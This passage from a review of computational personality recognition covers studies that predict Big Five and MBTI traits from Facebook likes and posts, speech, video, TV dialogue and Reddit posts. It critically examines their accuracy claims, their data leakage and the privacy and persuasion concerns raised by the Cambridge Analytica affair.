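Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, predicted traits without any text, using the likes of 58,466 American myPersonality users. A like recorded that a user had clicked a button to endorse a page, band, product or other item. They built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 likes, with 1 where the user had clicked and 0 elsewhere. Almost all of the cells were 0. They used singular value decomposition, which finds sets of likes that tend to occur together, to compress the table to 100 numbers per user. They then predicted each trait from these numbers using linear regression with ten-fold cross-validation.

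The predictions correlated .43 with self-reported openness and .40 with extraversion, but no more than .30 with the other three traits. Some of the useful likes had no obvious link to what they predicted. People who liked Hello Kitty, for example, tended to be high in openness and low in conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability.

The researchers compared the .43 correlation for openness with the questionnaire's own retest correlation of .50, and concluded that a user's likes were roughly as informative as the test score. By the attenuation formula, likes were less informative than the test. If the questionnaire's reliability is .50, its scores correlate √.50 = .71 with true openness, and predictions that correlate .43 with those scores should correlate .43/.71 = .61 with true openness. The predictions therefore share 37 per cent of their variance with the trait, compared with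 50 per cent for the questionnaire scores. This is still a good result for likes, but it depends on the 20-item test being unusually unreliable. For the other traits, the predictions' correlations with the questionnaire scores were only about half the retest correlations.

The paper became famous mainly for its other predictions. The model distinguished gay from straight men "in 88% of cases", although fewer than 5 per cent of the users labelled gay had liked explicitly gay pages. The 88 per cent is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen gay man as more likely to be gay than a randomly chosen straight man. It is not the share of men the model would label correctly, which depends on the cut-off and on how many men are gay (4.3 per cent in this sample). Kosinski and colleagues warned that companies, governments or acquaintances could make such inferences without people's consent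 or knowledge, and that even a wrong inference could put someone in danger.

### Testing a language model of personality as a psychological test

Most earlier studies had checked only how closely predictions matched self-reports. Park and colleagues also checked whether language-based predictions met the other standards that psychologists apply to a test. They trained their models on 66,732 myPersonality users and kept 4,824 others for evaluation. Their features were the 24,530 words and phrases, a second version of these that recorded only whether each was used, and the 2,000 topics. They discarded features with little relation to the trait and compressed the rest to 5,106 numbers. Finally, they used ridge regression, which penalises large weights so that the model relies less on chance patterns.

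| Trait | LIWC categories (Schwartz and colleagues) | Words, phrases and topics (Schwartz and colleagues) | Words, phrases and topics (Park and colleagues) | Likes (Kosinski and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .29 | .42 | .43 | .43 |
| Conscientiousness | .29 | .35 | .37 | .30 or less |
| Extraversion | .27 | .38 | .42 | .40 |
| Agreeableness | .25 | .31 | .35 | .30 or less |
| Neuroticism | .21 | .31 | .35 | .30 or less |

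The average correlation with self-reports was .38. It was .34 for users who had answered 20 questions and .41 for those who had answered 100, as one would expect if errors in the questionnaire lowered the correlation. However, it was no higher than this for the 348 people who had completed a 336-item questionnaire.

To check stability, the researchers made separate predictions from posts in different six-month periods. Predictions from neighbouring periods correlated .70 on average, ranging from .62 for neuroticism to .76 for conscientiousness. Between the first and last periods, at least a year apart, the average was .61. Questionnaires typically have retest correlations of .65 to .85. The predictions are therefore fairly reliable, but a stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Someone's hobbies, age and gender also affect their posts in stable ways. Schwartz and colleagues identified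 gender from the same kind of features with 92 per cent accuracy, and their age predictions correlated .84 with true age. A model can therefore gain some accuracy from average personality differences between men and women or between age groups, even if it cannot distinguish the personalities of two women of the same age.

The predictions also separated the five traits less clearly than the questionnaires did. Ignoring sign, the average correlation between traits was .29 in the predictions and .19 in the self-reports. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, the correlation was .44 in the predictions and .17 in the self-reports. Predicted scores for both traits rose with words such as "wonderful" and fell with swearing, so they may partly reflect a general pleasantness. The researchers could have removed the words the traits shared from the models, but expected this to lower accuracy.

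Friends had also rated 745 users, answering two questions per trait. The model's predictions correlated .39 with the users' self-reports, compared with .32 for the friends' ratings, a difference that could be due to chance. The predictions correlated .24 with the friends' ratings. The researchers had not used those ratings in training, so the .24 is better evidence than the .39 that the model had learned something about how people come across, and not only how they fill in questionnaires. The average of prediction and rating correlated .45 with self-reports, so each contained information that the other lacked.

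The evidence from other measures was more mixed. Predicted extraversion correlated slightly more with the number of Facebook friends than self-reported extraversion did (.23 versus .18), but predicted openness correlated less with liberal politics than self-reported openness did (.22 versus .32). People who described themselves as conscientious reported slightly fewer recent visits to a doctor, while people the model judged conscientious reported more. Still, 60 of the 70 correlations with such measures had the same sign for predictions and self-reports.

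### Computers against friends

Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell's much-quoted *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) compared a computer's judgements with those of Facebook friends. The study used 86,220 myPersonality users who had completed the 100-item questionnaire. A regression model predicted their traits from their likes, and friends described many of them with a ten-item questionnaire. Averaged over the five traits, the computer's judgements correlated .56 with self-reports, and the friends' judgements correlated .49. These correlations are equivalent to guessing correctly whether someone is high or low on a trait about 69 per cent of the time for the computer and 66 per cent for the friends.

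The computer had an advantage over the friends because the researchers trained it on other users' self-reports, the same kind of score they used to grade it. If people who like motivational pages tend to overrate their own conscientiousness, the model will learn to overrate them too, and its measured accuracy will rise. A friend who knows that one of these people misses every deadline will give a lower rating, which counts as an error. The friends also saw no examples of how behaviour relates to questionnaire answers, and the researchers asked them to describe the person, not to guess the person's answers.

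The result shows that likes can be used to reproduce people's descriptions of themselves at least as well as a friend's brief description does. It does not show that the computer judges personality more accurately than friends do. Measurement error also complicates such comparisons. If self-reports had a reliability of .85 and a friend's two-question scales .50, a correlation of .49 between error-free scores would appear as .32, the figure that Park and colleagues found. The length of the friend's questionnaire can therefore change the correlation by more than the gap between .56 and .49.

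A fairer test is to predict outcomes that neither judge had trained on. Youyou and colleagues found that the computer's judgements predicted several of these, including substance use and political attitudes, better than the friends' did. This counts against the view that the model merely copied people's answering habits. But some likes reveal an outcome directly, as when someone likes a politician's page, and a trait score computed from likes may carry that information.

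### Shared tasks with different yardsticks

Even with large datasets, studies were hard to compare because researchers used different people, texts and measures of success. Shared tasks, in which several teams work on the same data, were meant to solve this. *Workshop on Computational Personality Recognition* (Celli, Pianesi and colleagues, 2013) describes a task with eight teams and two datasets, the Essays corpus and posts by 250 myPersonality users. But the organisers let the teams choose their own data, split it into training and test sets as they liked, and report different measures. The paper's results table therefore mixes accuracy, typical error on a single trait and two versions of the F-measure.

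The F-measure combines precision, the share of people labelled high on a trait who really are high, with recall, the share of high scorers whom the program finds:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Farnadi, Zoghbi and colleagues (2013), in *Recognising Personality Traits Using Facebook Status Updates*, computed F separately for high and low scorers and averaged the two, weighted by the size of each group. Of the 250 users, 176 counted as open, so a program that calls everyone open is right 70 per cent of the time. Its weighted F is .58, because it identifies none of the other 74. A classifier using LIWC was also right 70 per cent of the time, but its weighted F was .61.

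Iacobelli and Culotta (2013), in *Too Neurotic, Not Too Friendly*, merged each user's posts into one document so that the same person's posts could not appear in both the training and test sets, where a program could score well by recognising the writer. On four of the five traits, none of their five trained classifiers was then as accurate as always guessing the larger group. Markovikj and colleagues reported an average F of .904 on the same users. Celli and colleagues credited this result to careful selection from a very large set of features, but with only 250 people it probably reflects overfitting, as in Oberlander and Nowson's first weblog study.

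The overview also concluded that word lists and social information helped more than words and phrases alone, but Schwartz and colleagues found the opposite that year. Sample size probably explains the disagreement. With an open vocabulary, a model must learn weights for thousands of features, and 250 people are too few for that. A list such as LIWC needs less data because it already groups rare words together.

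The 2014 workshop moved to video blogs and mobile phone data. For the video blogs, teams predicted viewers' impressions of the speaker, so the results concerned perceived personality and were not comparable with results for self-reports. PAN, a series of shared tasks on analysing texts and their authors, added personality in 2015. Teams predicted the self-reported traits of Twitter users in English, Spanish, Italian and Dutch, on a scale from −0.5 to +0.5. The organisers scored these predictions by root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of an error, and ranked teams by combining this score with accuracy on age and gender.

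An error on such a scale is hard to interpret without knowing how much the scores vary. If their standard deviation is .16, predicting the average score for everyone produces an error of .160, and predictions that correlate .35 with the true scores reduce it only to .150. Both errors look small on a scale one unit wide, so a reader could mistake either for the result of a near-perfect system.

*Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, in which the pooled correlations between traits predicted from social media and measured traits ranged from .29 for agreeableness to .40 for extraversion. These figures are close to those from myPersonality.

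### Cambridge Analytica and the end of myPersonality

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, had collected the data with a personality quiz, separate from myPersonality, that about 270,000 people installed. Facebook's rules at the time let an application collect data about its users' friends, most of whom had never heard of the quiz. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

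Facebook had already ended most access to friends' data by 2015, and after the affair it restricted applications much further. It suspended myPersonality in April 2018, and Stillwell and Kosinski stopped sharing the data with other researchers. In May, *New Scientist* reported that a working password for the dataset had been available online for about four years. Facebook banned the application in August, saying its operators had refused an audit and shared data with only limited protections. Later researchers could still get the small 2013 sample, but they could no longer check or extend the large studies based on the full data.

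### What is known about persuasion

The central allegation was that Cambridge Analytica had used personality profiles to sway the 2016 American presidential election and the British referendum on leaving the European Union. The company had advertised its ability to profile voters, but no public evidence shows that the profiles changed either result. In 2020, after examining the company's records, the UK Information Commissioner's Office concluded that the company's methods were mostly standard. It found no significant involvement by the company in the referendum.

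Better evidence comes from three advertising field experiments that Sandra Matz, Kosinski and colleagues published in 2017, which reached more than 3.5 million Facebook users. In one, they showed advertisements for beauty products in an extraverted or an introverted style to women whose likes suggested one trait or the other. Women who saw the style that matched their trait were about 1.5 times as likely to buy something. The relative effect was large, but the absolute effect was tiny, with 390 purchases among about 3.1 million people. Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's software chooses which members of a target group see an advertisement, and may choose different people for different versions. Some of the apparent effect could therefore come from differences between the groups who saw them.

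Profiles don't need to be very accurate for such targeting to work. A guess that is right 63 per cent of the time is a poor basis for judging one person, but it shifts the average of a large audience. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* attributes "a powerful persuasion effect on voters in different elections" to these algorithms and cites a study by Brahim Zarouali and colleagues. That study found that political advertisements were more persuasive when they matched people's personality, but it measured participants' responses in experiments, not how they voted.

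## 2008 to 2022: speech, video and multi-party dialogue

While some researchers analysed the posts of tens of thousands of Facebook users, others followed Mairesse and colleagues' work on recorded conversation and studied how people sound and move. The studies of sound and movement had much smaller samples because it is slow and expensive to record people and find others to rate them.

### What voice, face and turn-taking add to words

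A transcript of "that's fine" doesn't show whether the speaker answered at once in a loud voice or after a long pause while looking away. Programs can measure such differences by computing pitch, loudness, speaking rate and pause length from audio, and amount of movement and time spent facing the camera from video. In group conversations, they can also count turns, overlaps in speech and short interjections such as "uh-huh".

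Listeners judge people by their voices. Mohammadi and Vinciarelli, in *Automatic Personality Perception* (2012), review psychological studies in which faster speakers generally seemed more competent, and louder ones more extraverted and emotionally stable. Results for pitch vary more. Among Americans, a higher voice went with lower extraversion in women but higher extraversion in men.

In *Multimodal Recognition of Social Behaviors and Personality Traits in Small Group Interaction*, Lepri adopts Alex Pentland's view that some of these signals are reliable because they are too hard to fake. They can't all be that hard to fake, since actors and newsreaders train their voices.

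### Joining features early or merging predictions late

Researchers combine sound, video and words in two main ways. In early fusion, they put all the features into one list and train one model on it. In late fusion, they train a separate model on each stream and then merge the predictions, for example by a weighted average. Early fusion can pick up combinations of features across streams, which late fusion misses, but it gives the model more features in which to find chance patterns. Late fusion needs fewer weights at the merging step.

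How much a second stream helps depends on how far it repeats the first. If two predictions correlate r₁ and r₂ with a trait score and c with each other, the best weighted average of them explains this share of the score's variance:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × c) / (1 − c²)

Their shares add up when the predictions are unrelated, since c is then zero. If c equals r₂/r₁, the weaker prediction adds nothing and R² stays at r₁².

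Biel and Gatica-Perez, in *The YouTube Lens*, predicted how extraverted video bloggers seemed to viewers. Sound features explained 31 per cent of the variance, video features 8 per cent, and a single model using both 36 per cent. If the two sets of features had been unrelated, together they would have explained about 39 per cent, so the video features seem to have repeated little of the information in the sound. Biel and Gatica-Perez also built features that combine sound and video, such as the ratio of time spent looking at the camera while speaking to time spent looking at it while silent. This ratio correlated .21 with perceived extraversion, although the total time spent looking at the camera did not correlate with it. Adding the new features to the combined model did not improve its predictions of extraversion.

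### The Mission Survival meetings

In *Multimodal Recognition of Personality Traits in Social Interactions*, Pianesi, Mana and colleagues (2008) tried to recognise the traits of people in meetings. Lepri's thesis describes the data and experiments in detail. Twelve groups of four imagined they had survived a disaster, such as a plane crash, and had to agree how to rank 15 items by their importance for survival. Beforehand, participants filled in questionnaires on extraversion and on locus of control, which is how far people believe they control what happens to them.

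The researchers computed 22 sound features and three measures of fidgeting (head, hands and body) for each minute of the meetings. A support vector machine then classified people as low, medium or high on each trait, with "medium" covering everyone within one standard deviation of the average. Calling everyone medium would have been right 67 per cent of the time. For extraversion, the classifier was right 89 per cent of the time when it used all of the person's own features and the fidgeting of the other three people. Adding selected sound features of those three raised this to 94 per cent. Lepri concluded that the social context helps to reveal personality.

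These accuracies are probably much too high. Lepri divided the data into training and test sets by minute, and describes no step to keep each person's minutes in the same set. The program could therefore have recognised a voice from the training set and repeated that person's label. Some features, such as the resonant frequencies of the voice, are well suited to this because they depend partly on the speaker's anatomy. The other members' features may also have helped by identifying the group.

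Lepri also predicted the questionnaire scores themselves, this time leaving out one person at a time, which avoids the problem. The average squared error for extraversion was 19.5, compared with 63.6 for a model that gives everyone the same score. The 63.6 is doubtful, because that model's error can't be lower than the variance of the scores, and the standard deviation of 10.3 in the thesis implies a variance of 106. If both error figures were right, the 69 per cent reduction would imply a correlation of about .83 with self-reports, far above anything else in this field.

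Biel and Gatica-Perez cite a more modest result from a 2009 publication by Lepri and colleagues. In about six hours of meetings, the features explained up to 22 per cent of the variance in self-reported extraversion. That corresponds to a correlation of .47, or to guessing correctly about 66 per cent of the time whether a person is in the more or less extraverted half of the group. This is still better than the results from essays, but the sample was 48 people, so the true correlation could be from about .2 to .7.

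### Strangers' impressions of radio voices and video bloggers

Most of the larger datasets contain no self-reports. Mohammadi and Vinciarelli took 640 clips, mostly ten seconds long, of 322 people speaking on French-language Swiss radio. Eleven judges who did not speak French each rated every clip using the ten-item BFI-10. Because the judges could not follow the words, their ratings should depend mainly on the voice.

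Any two judges agreed only weakly, with average correlations of .12 to .28 depending on the trait. Averaging the judges' ratings makes them more reliable, as it did with the listeners in Mairesse and colleagues' study. If the average correlation between two judges is r, the average of eleven judges' ratings has a reliability of 11r/(1 + 10r), which is .60 to .81 here. For classification, the researchers labelled a clip high on a trait if most judges had placed it in the upper half of their own ratings. They kept all clips of the same speaker together when dividing the data, so their program could not succeed by recognising voices.

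The program was 60 to 72 per cent accurate, and for every trait except openness it did significantly better than always choosing the larger group. Varied pitch made people seem more extraverted, and long pauses made them seem less so. Accuracy improved for some traits when the researchers kept only clips on which more judges agreed.

Conscientiousness was unusually easy to predict, probably because about half of the clips came from professional broadcasters. The judges did not know this, but their conscientiousness ratings alone separated professionals from other speakers about 70 per cent of the time. Mohammadi and Vinciarelli point out that radio speakers try to sound organised and reliable. The program may therefore have learned to detect trained voices, which are weak evidence of how conscientious the speakers are.

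People also attribute traits to robots and animated characters. Mohammadi and Vinciarelli hold that machines have no personality to recognise, so one can only predict which traits people will attribute to them.

Biel and Gatica-Perez collected impressions of 442 video bloggers. Five online workers watched about a minute of each blogger and answered ten questions. Agreement between two viewers was .39 for extraversion but only .13 for emotional stability. Averaging five viewers' ratings raised the reliabilities to .76 and .42. Viewers rated bloggers who spoke loudly and moved a lot as more extraverted. A model combining cues from sound and video explained 36 per cent of the variance in extraversion ratings and about 10 per cent in conscientiousness and openness. For agreeableness and emotional stability, it did no better than predicting the average score for everyone.

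Disagreement among the viewers may partly explain the result for emotional stability. It is a weaker explanation for agreeableness, on which viewers agreed more than on any other trait except extraversion. They must have judged agreeableness from cues that the program did not measure, and Biel and Gatica-Perez suggest that smiling was one of them.

### The First Impressions challenge

In 2016 the organisation ChaLearn held a competition on a much larger collection. Ponce-López, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *ChaLearn LAP 2016*, describe 10,000 short YouTube clips of people speaking to a camera, with scores for what they call "apparent" personality traits. The clips lasted about 15 seconds. Online workers compared them in pairs, because one worker's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3. The organisers then gave each clip a level on each trait so that, for clips with levels a and b,

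probability that a worker chooses the first clip = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

fitted the workers' choices as closely as possible.

ChaLearn's *Data description* shows that a single word stood for each trait, such as "friendly" for extraversion, "authentic" for agreeableness and "comfortable" for emotional stability. In the Big Five, though, friendliness is closer to agreeableness, and someone can look comfortable for 15 seconds and still worry a lot. The scores are good evidence of who seemed friendly but weaker evidence of who seemed extraverted.

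*Final Ranking Leaderboard & Paper Writing* (vponcel, 2016), a forum post announcing the second-round results for the organisers, gives the top three "mean accuracy" scores as .913, .912 and .910. This measure is 1 minus the average absolute difference between predicted and actual personality scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1, so .913 does not mean that 91 per cent of answers were correct. Suppose the personality scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of .15. Predicting the average for everyone then gives an average error of .15 × √(2/π) = .12 and an "accuracy" of .88. An accuracy of .913 would correspond to a correlation of about .69, or to placing 74 per cent of clips in the correct half, which is a good result but much less striking than 91 per cent.

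### Why these results are not comparable with those on essays

| Data | Behaviour | Source of trait scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays corpus | 20 minutes of writing, about 2,500 students | Self-reports | 56% in the correct half for extraversion |
| Mission Survival | One-minute slices, 48 people | Self-reports | 94% in the correct one of three classes for extraversion (67% by always guessing "medium") |
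| Swiss radio | Clips of about 10 seconds, 322 people | 11 strangers | 60 to 72% in the correct half, depending on the trait |
| Video blogs | One minute, 442 people | 5 strangers | 36% of variance explained for extraversion |
| First Impressions | About 15 seconds, 10,000 clips | Strangers' comparisons of pairs | .913, averaged over traits (1 minus the average error) |

The results would not be comparable even on the same measure, because the trait scores come from different sources. Strangers' impressions are easier to predict than self-reports, as in Mairesse and colleagues' recordings, because the strangers knew only the material that the programs analysed.

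*Twenty Years of Personality Computing* cites a meta-analysis by Joanne Hinds and Adam Joinson in which human judges' ratings correlated .38 on average with self-reports. The video-blog model's predictions of extraversion correlated about √.36 = .60 with viewers' impressions. If those impressions also correlate .38 with self-reports, and the part the model captures is no more accurate than the rest, its predictions should correlate roughly .60 × .38 = .23 with the bloggers' own descriptions. The model would then place 70 per cent of bloggers in the correct half by viewers' impressions, but only about 57 per cent by self-reports. The second figure is almost the same as the result for extraversion on essays.

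### Why dialogue is a separate problem

What people say in a conversation, unlike what they write in an essay, depends partly on their partner. Lepri, Mana and Pianesi (2012), in *Multimodal Recognition of Personality Traits in Human-Computer Collaborative Tasks*, had people work with a computer that cooperated to different degrees. Their programs could detect emotional stability however cooperative the computer was, but could detect agreeableness and conscientiousness only when it was moderately uncooperative. One likely reason is that almost everyone is pleasant to a helpful partner, so being pleasant to one is little evidence of agreeableness. Batrinca, Mana and colleagues (2016), in *Multimodal Personality Recognition in Collaborative Goal-Oriented Tasks*, likewise found that some traits showed more or less clearly depending on whether the partner was a person or a machine.

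*Twenty Years of Personality Computing* cites evidence that agreeable or calm behaviour tends to bring out the same behaviour in others. A speaker's warmth may therefore reflect their partner's personality as much as their own, and a program that reads only one side of the conversation can't separate the two.

A short conversation also shows mainly a personality state, which is how someone thinks, feels and acts at that moment. One conversation, like any single act, is weak evidence of a trait, and several conversations with different partners are better evidence. Some researchers have tried to recognise the states instead. *Towards a dynamic view of personality*, for example, is about classifying states in everyday situations.

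### Friends as a dataset

Private conversations are hard to collect, so many researchers have used scripts. *Learning Personas from Dialogue with Attentive Memory Networks* (2018) presents a model that sorts film characters into 72 stock types based on their lines. But a character can't fill in a questionnaire and does nothing outside the script, so the only available trait scores are someone's impressions. The writers may also have exaggerated the traits to make the character recognisable.

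Jiang, Zhang and Choi built FriendsPersona, the best-known dataset of this kind, from the first four seasons of the television comedy *Friends* (*Automatic Text-based Personality Recognition on Monologues and Multiparty Dialogues*, 2019). Their software moved a window of five utterances through each scene, counted how often each character spoke, and cut out an extract around each peak in a character's count. That character became the extract's main speaker. This produced 711 extracts, which contain 8,157 utterances according to *Affective-NLI* (2024), or about 11 per extract.

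Three online workers read each extract and rated its main speaker −1, 0 or 1 on each trait. The researchers added up the three ratings and split the totals at the median into high and low. Each label therefore describes how a character came across in one short extract. The same character can be labelled high on agreeableness in one extract and low in the next, which makes sense for a temporary state but not for a stable trait.

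The workers did not agree much. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and Jiang and colleagues report a value of .21 for the three workers together. They also report an average of .55 for pairs of workers. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because kappa for a group is normally close to the average for its pairs. The .55 may be the observed agreement before the correction for chance, which would fit a kappa of .21 if chance agreement was about .43.

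Jiang and colleagues tested several neural networks. One was RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on general text, which they trained further on the labelled extracts. They replaced the speakers' names with neutral codes. The table gives the best result for each trait and the accuracy from always choosing the larger class.

| Trait | Essays: larger class | Essays: best model | *Friends*: larger class | *Friends*: best model |
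|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 51.5% | 65.9% | 65.0% | 68.5% |
| Conscientiousness | 50.8% | 60.1% | 53.6% | 58.7% |
| Extraversion | 51.7% | 60.6% | 56.1% | 64.2% |
| Agreeableness | 53.1% | 59.7% | 57.0% | 65.6% |
| Neuroticism | 50.0% | 61.1% | 53.3% | 60.2% |

Average accuracy is higher on *Friends* (63.4 versus 61.5 per cent), but the gain over always guessing the larger class is smaller (6.4 versus 10.0 points). For openness, the gain is 3.5 points, within the margin of error for 711 extracts. Even these gains may be too high, because the software cut several extracts from the same scene, so related extracts could end up in both the training and test sets. A model might also recognise a character by a favourite topic or phrase, despite the neutral codes, and repeat the label that character usually gets.

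The other speakers' lines rarely helped. When Jiang and colleagues gave RoBERTa the whole extract instead of only the main speaker's lines, its accuracy for extraversion fell from 64.2 to 60.1 per cent. They explain that their models were designed for text by one person. A model that can't track who is answering whom may attribute another character's joke to the main speaker, so the result doesn't show that the other speakers' words are uninformative.

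Later datasets are larger. *Affective-NLI* also uses CPED, a collection of about 12,000 dialogues by 392 characters from 40 Chinese television shows. That is about 30 dialogues per character, enough to at least look for recurring behaviour. *Affective-NLI* justifies using scripts by citing a book that found the language of *Friends* to be basically the same as natural conversation. That finding supports using scripts to study how people talk, but readers' impressions of a character are still not equivalent to a real person's trait scores.

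In *Revealing Personality Traits* (2024), Lei Sun, Jinming Zhao and Qin Jin presented PersonalityEvd, a dataset that labels a speaker's state in one dialogue separately from the speaker's trait across many, with written evidence for each label. A model must first identify what someone did in a particular situation, then infer the state, then infer the trait from states that recur. A reader can use the evidence to check whether a judgement of "high extraversion" rests on one lively conversation or on a pattern, but not whether the person would agree with it.

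## 2015 to 2022: Myers-Briggs labels, neural networks and the limits of accuracy

After Facebook banned myPersonality in 2018, researchers needed other text by people whose personality was known. Some were already using text by people who state their Myers-Briggs (MBTI) type online. A code such as INTP is free to collect, easy to find with a text search, and gives a classifier the either-or labels it needs, one for each of the four letters. Psychologists distrust the MBTI because it cuts continuous scores into types. Of the 60 studies that Fang and colleagues reviewed, 45 used the Big Five and 14 the MBTI.

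### Collecting types from Twitter, Reddit and a forum

For *Personality Traits on Twitter*, Plank and Hovy (2015) collected 1.2 million English tweets by people who had stated their Myers-Briggs type. Štajner and Yenikent (2020), in *A Survey of Automatic Personality Detection from Texts*, report that the resulting classifiers beat always guessing the larger class on only two of the four divides, extraversion or introversion (72.5 per cent correct) and thinking or feeling (61.5 per cent). Verhoeven, Daelemans and Plank (2016) published TwiSty, a similar collection in six European languages. Classifiers trained on it had F-measures between .47 and .79.

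Larger collections came from Reddit, a discussion site with more than a million topic groups, called subreddits. Users can show a flair, a short label beside their name, and in subreddits about the MBTI it usually gives their type. Gjurković and Šnajder (2018), in *Reddit*, searched the flairs for four-letter type codes, discarded false matches such as "KentJude" (which contains ENTJ) and dropped anyone who claimed more than one type. They then gathered the remaining users' comments since 2015, which came to 583 million words by 13,631 people. These users had written about 43,000 words each on average, ten times as much as the Facebook users in Schwartz and colleagues' study. For their experiments, Gjurković and Šnajder used MBTI9k, a subset containing the 9,111 people who had written more than 1,000 words.

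Another popular dataset, available on the data-sharing site Kaggle, holds the last 50 posts of 8,675 members of the PersonalityCafe forum, or about 1,300 words per person.

In *PANDORA Talks*, Gjurković, Karan and colleagues (2020) added Big Five scores to the Reddit data. These were much harder to collect than MBTI types because people had taken many different tests and reported the results as raw scores, percentages, percentiles or phrases such as "rock-bottom". The team extracted the scores with software and by hand, then converted them to percentiles. They left out scores from services that infer personality from text, because a program trained on those would learn to reproduce another program's output. The dataset, PANDORA, covers 10,288 users, of whom 9,084 have an MBTI type, 1,608 have Big Five scores and 393 have both.

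Among those 393 people, the letters were clearly related to the Big Five. Introversion correlated −.75 with extraversion, perceiving −.58 with conscientiousness, thinking −.55 with agreeableness and intuition .43 with openness. The correlation for introversion is close to the strongest possible for a label with only two values. If extraversion percentiles were evenly spread, a label that split them at the midpoint would correlate only .87 with them. Gjurković and colleagues therefore tried to use the plentiful MBTI types to help predict the scarcer Big Five scores. They trained MBTI classifiers on users without Big Five scores and applied them to users with both labels, where the classifiers got all four letters right 45 per cent of the time. The predicted letters were less closely related to the Big Five than the true ones.

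### Self-selected users and rare types

People in these datasets know the MBTI, have joined discussions about it and have chosen to show their type. They differ greatly from the public, as Gjurković and Šnajder found when they compared their users with estimates for the United States.

| | US public | MBTI9k |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted | 50.7% | 78.1% |
| Intuitive | 26.7% | 87.4% |
| Thinking | 40.2% | 64.4% |
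| Perceiving | 45.9% | 58.2% |
| INTP | 3.3% | 25.3% |
| ESFJ | 12.3% | 0.4% |

A program that labels everyone intuitive would be right 87 per cent of the time on the MBTI9k dataset but only 27 per cent of the time on the American public. A trained classifier can learn the same bias, because it learns how common each label is as well as which words go with it.

The imbalance also leaves very few examples of some types. The researchers found only 16 ESFJs and 23 ESTJs by searching flairs, so they also searched comments for statements such as "I am an ESFJ". MBTI9k still has only about 36 ESFJs, and a program can do badly on all of them without visibly lowering its overall accuracy.

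Common types can also make a weak result look strong. The best model got all four letters right for 42 per cent of users, compared with 25 per cent for always guessing INTP. Gjurković and Šnajder report that one of their models got at least three letters right for 82 per cent of users, and they compare this to the reliability of standardised tests. But always guessing INTP would get at least three letters right for 68 per cent of users, because that share of the sample is either INTP or one of the four types that differ from it by one letter (INTJ, INFP, ISTP and ENTP).

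### Posts that give away the label

When a post begins "as an INTJ", a program can use the stated type instead of inferring it from the rest of the text. This is called label leakage, and it is a problem because the people whose type one wants to predict usually won't have stated it. To reduce leakage, Gjurković and Šnajder removed all comments from 122 subreddits about the MBTI and replaced type names and related terms elsewhere with placeholders.

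Some leakage remained, as the phrase "i'm an extrovert" and the number of comments a user had made in MBTI groups were still among the most informative features for extraversion or introversion. The results for different features suggest that such clues mattered. The table gives the macro-F, the plain average of the F-measures for the two sides of a divide, so the rarer side counts as much as the more common one. The baseline scored about 50.

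| Features | Extraversion or introversion | Sensing or intuition | Thinking or feeling | Judging or perceiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC categories | 55.0 | 49.8 | 65.0 | 57.4 |
| Word sequences | 81.0 | 73.6 | 66.4 | 71.8 |
| Best model with all features | 82.8 | 79.2 | 67.2 | 74.8 |

LIWC did almost as well as the word sequences at predicting thinking or feeling, but was 26 points worse for extraversion or introversion. In Schwartz and colleagues' Facebook data, replacing LIWC with words, phrases and topics raised the correlation with extraversion from .27 to .38, which adds only about four points of accuracy. Gjurković and Šnajder attribute the success of word sequences to the size of their dataset, and this probably explains part of the gap. But an ordinary difference in style should also have shown up in LIWC's categories for social life and emotion, whereas a few phrases in which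 people describe themselves would show up mainly in the word sequences.

### How much of a type shows in text

Štajner and Yenikent argue that short posts seldom reveal two of the MBTI's dimensions. Sensing versus intuition is about how people process information, and a tweet that mentions raw data doesn't show whether the writer cares about the figures or about what they might mean. Judging versus perceiving depends largely on how people plan and organise, which few tweets describe.

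To test this, they took 96 users from Plank and Hovy's data, six of each type, and gave 50 tweets from each user to two annotators who knew the MBTI well, a computational linguist and someone with a background in psychology. For each divide, the annotators could choose a side, say the signals were mixed or say there was not enough signal.

| Number of users | Extraversion or introversion | Sensing or intuition | Thinking or feeling | Judging or perceiving |
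|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not enough signal: linguist | 0 | 30 | 8 | 57 |
| Not enough signal: psychologist | 10 | 16 | 10 | 32 |
| Chose a side: linguist | 83 | 53 | 68 | 32 |
| Chose a side: psychologist | 60 | 64 | 68 | 40 |

The paper labels these figures as percentages, but nearly all the columns add up to 96, the number of users. Both annotators chose a side for about 53 per cent of users on extraversion or introversion, but for only about 15 per cent on judging or perceiving. When an annotator chose a side, it matched the user's stated type between 44 and 77 per cent of the time, depending on the annotator and the dimension, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

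The experiment supports the claim that a reader can learn little about these two divides from 50 tweets. It is weaker evidence that text contains no trace of them, because over thousands of words, a program can add up tendencies too slight for a reader to notice. The PANDORA correlations suggest that text does contain some trace. Perceiving correlates −.58 with conscientiousness, and Park and colleagues' predictions from Facebook posts correlated .37 with conscientiousness. If the part of conscientiousness that shows in posts is typical of the rest, those predictions should correlate about .58 × .37 = .21 (ignoring sign) with the judging or perceiving label, a signal weak enough to be hard to see in 50 tweets.

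In 2018 Fabio Celli and Bruno Lepri compared how well MBTI types and Big Five traits could be predicted from Twitter data, using the same features and the same kind of classifier for both. According to Štajner and Yenikent, average accuracy was 65 per cent for the MBTI and 61 per cent for the Big Five. Fang and colleagues would expect the Big Five to be easier to predict, because it came from the study of language and the MBTI did not.

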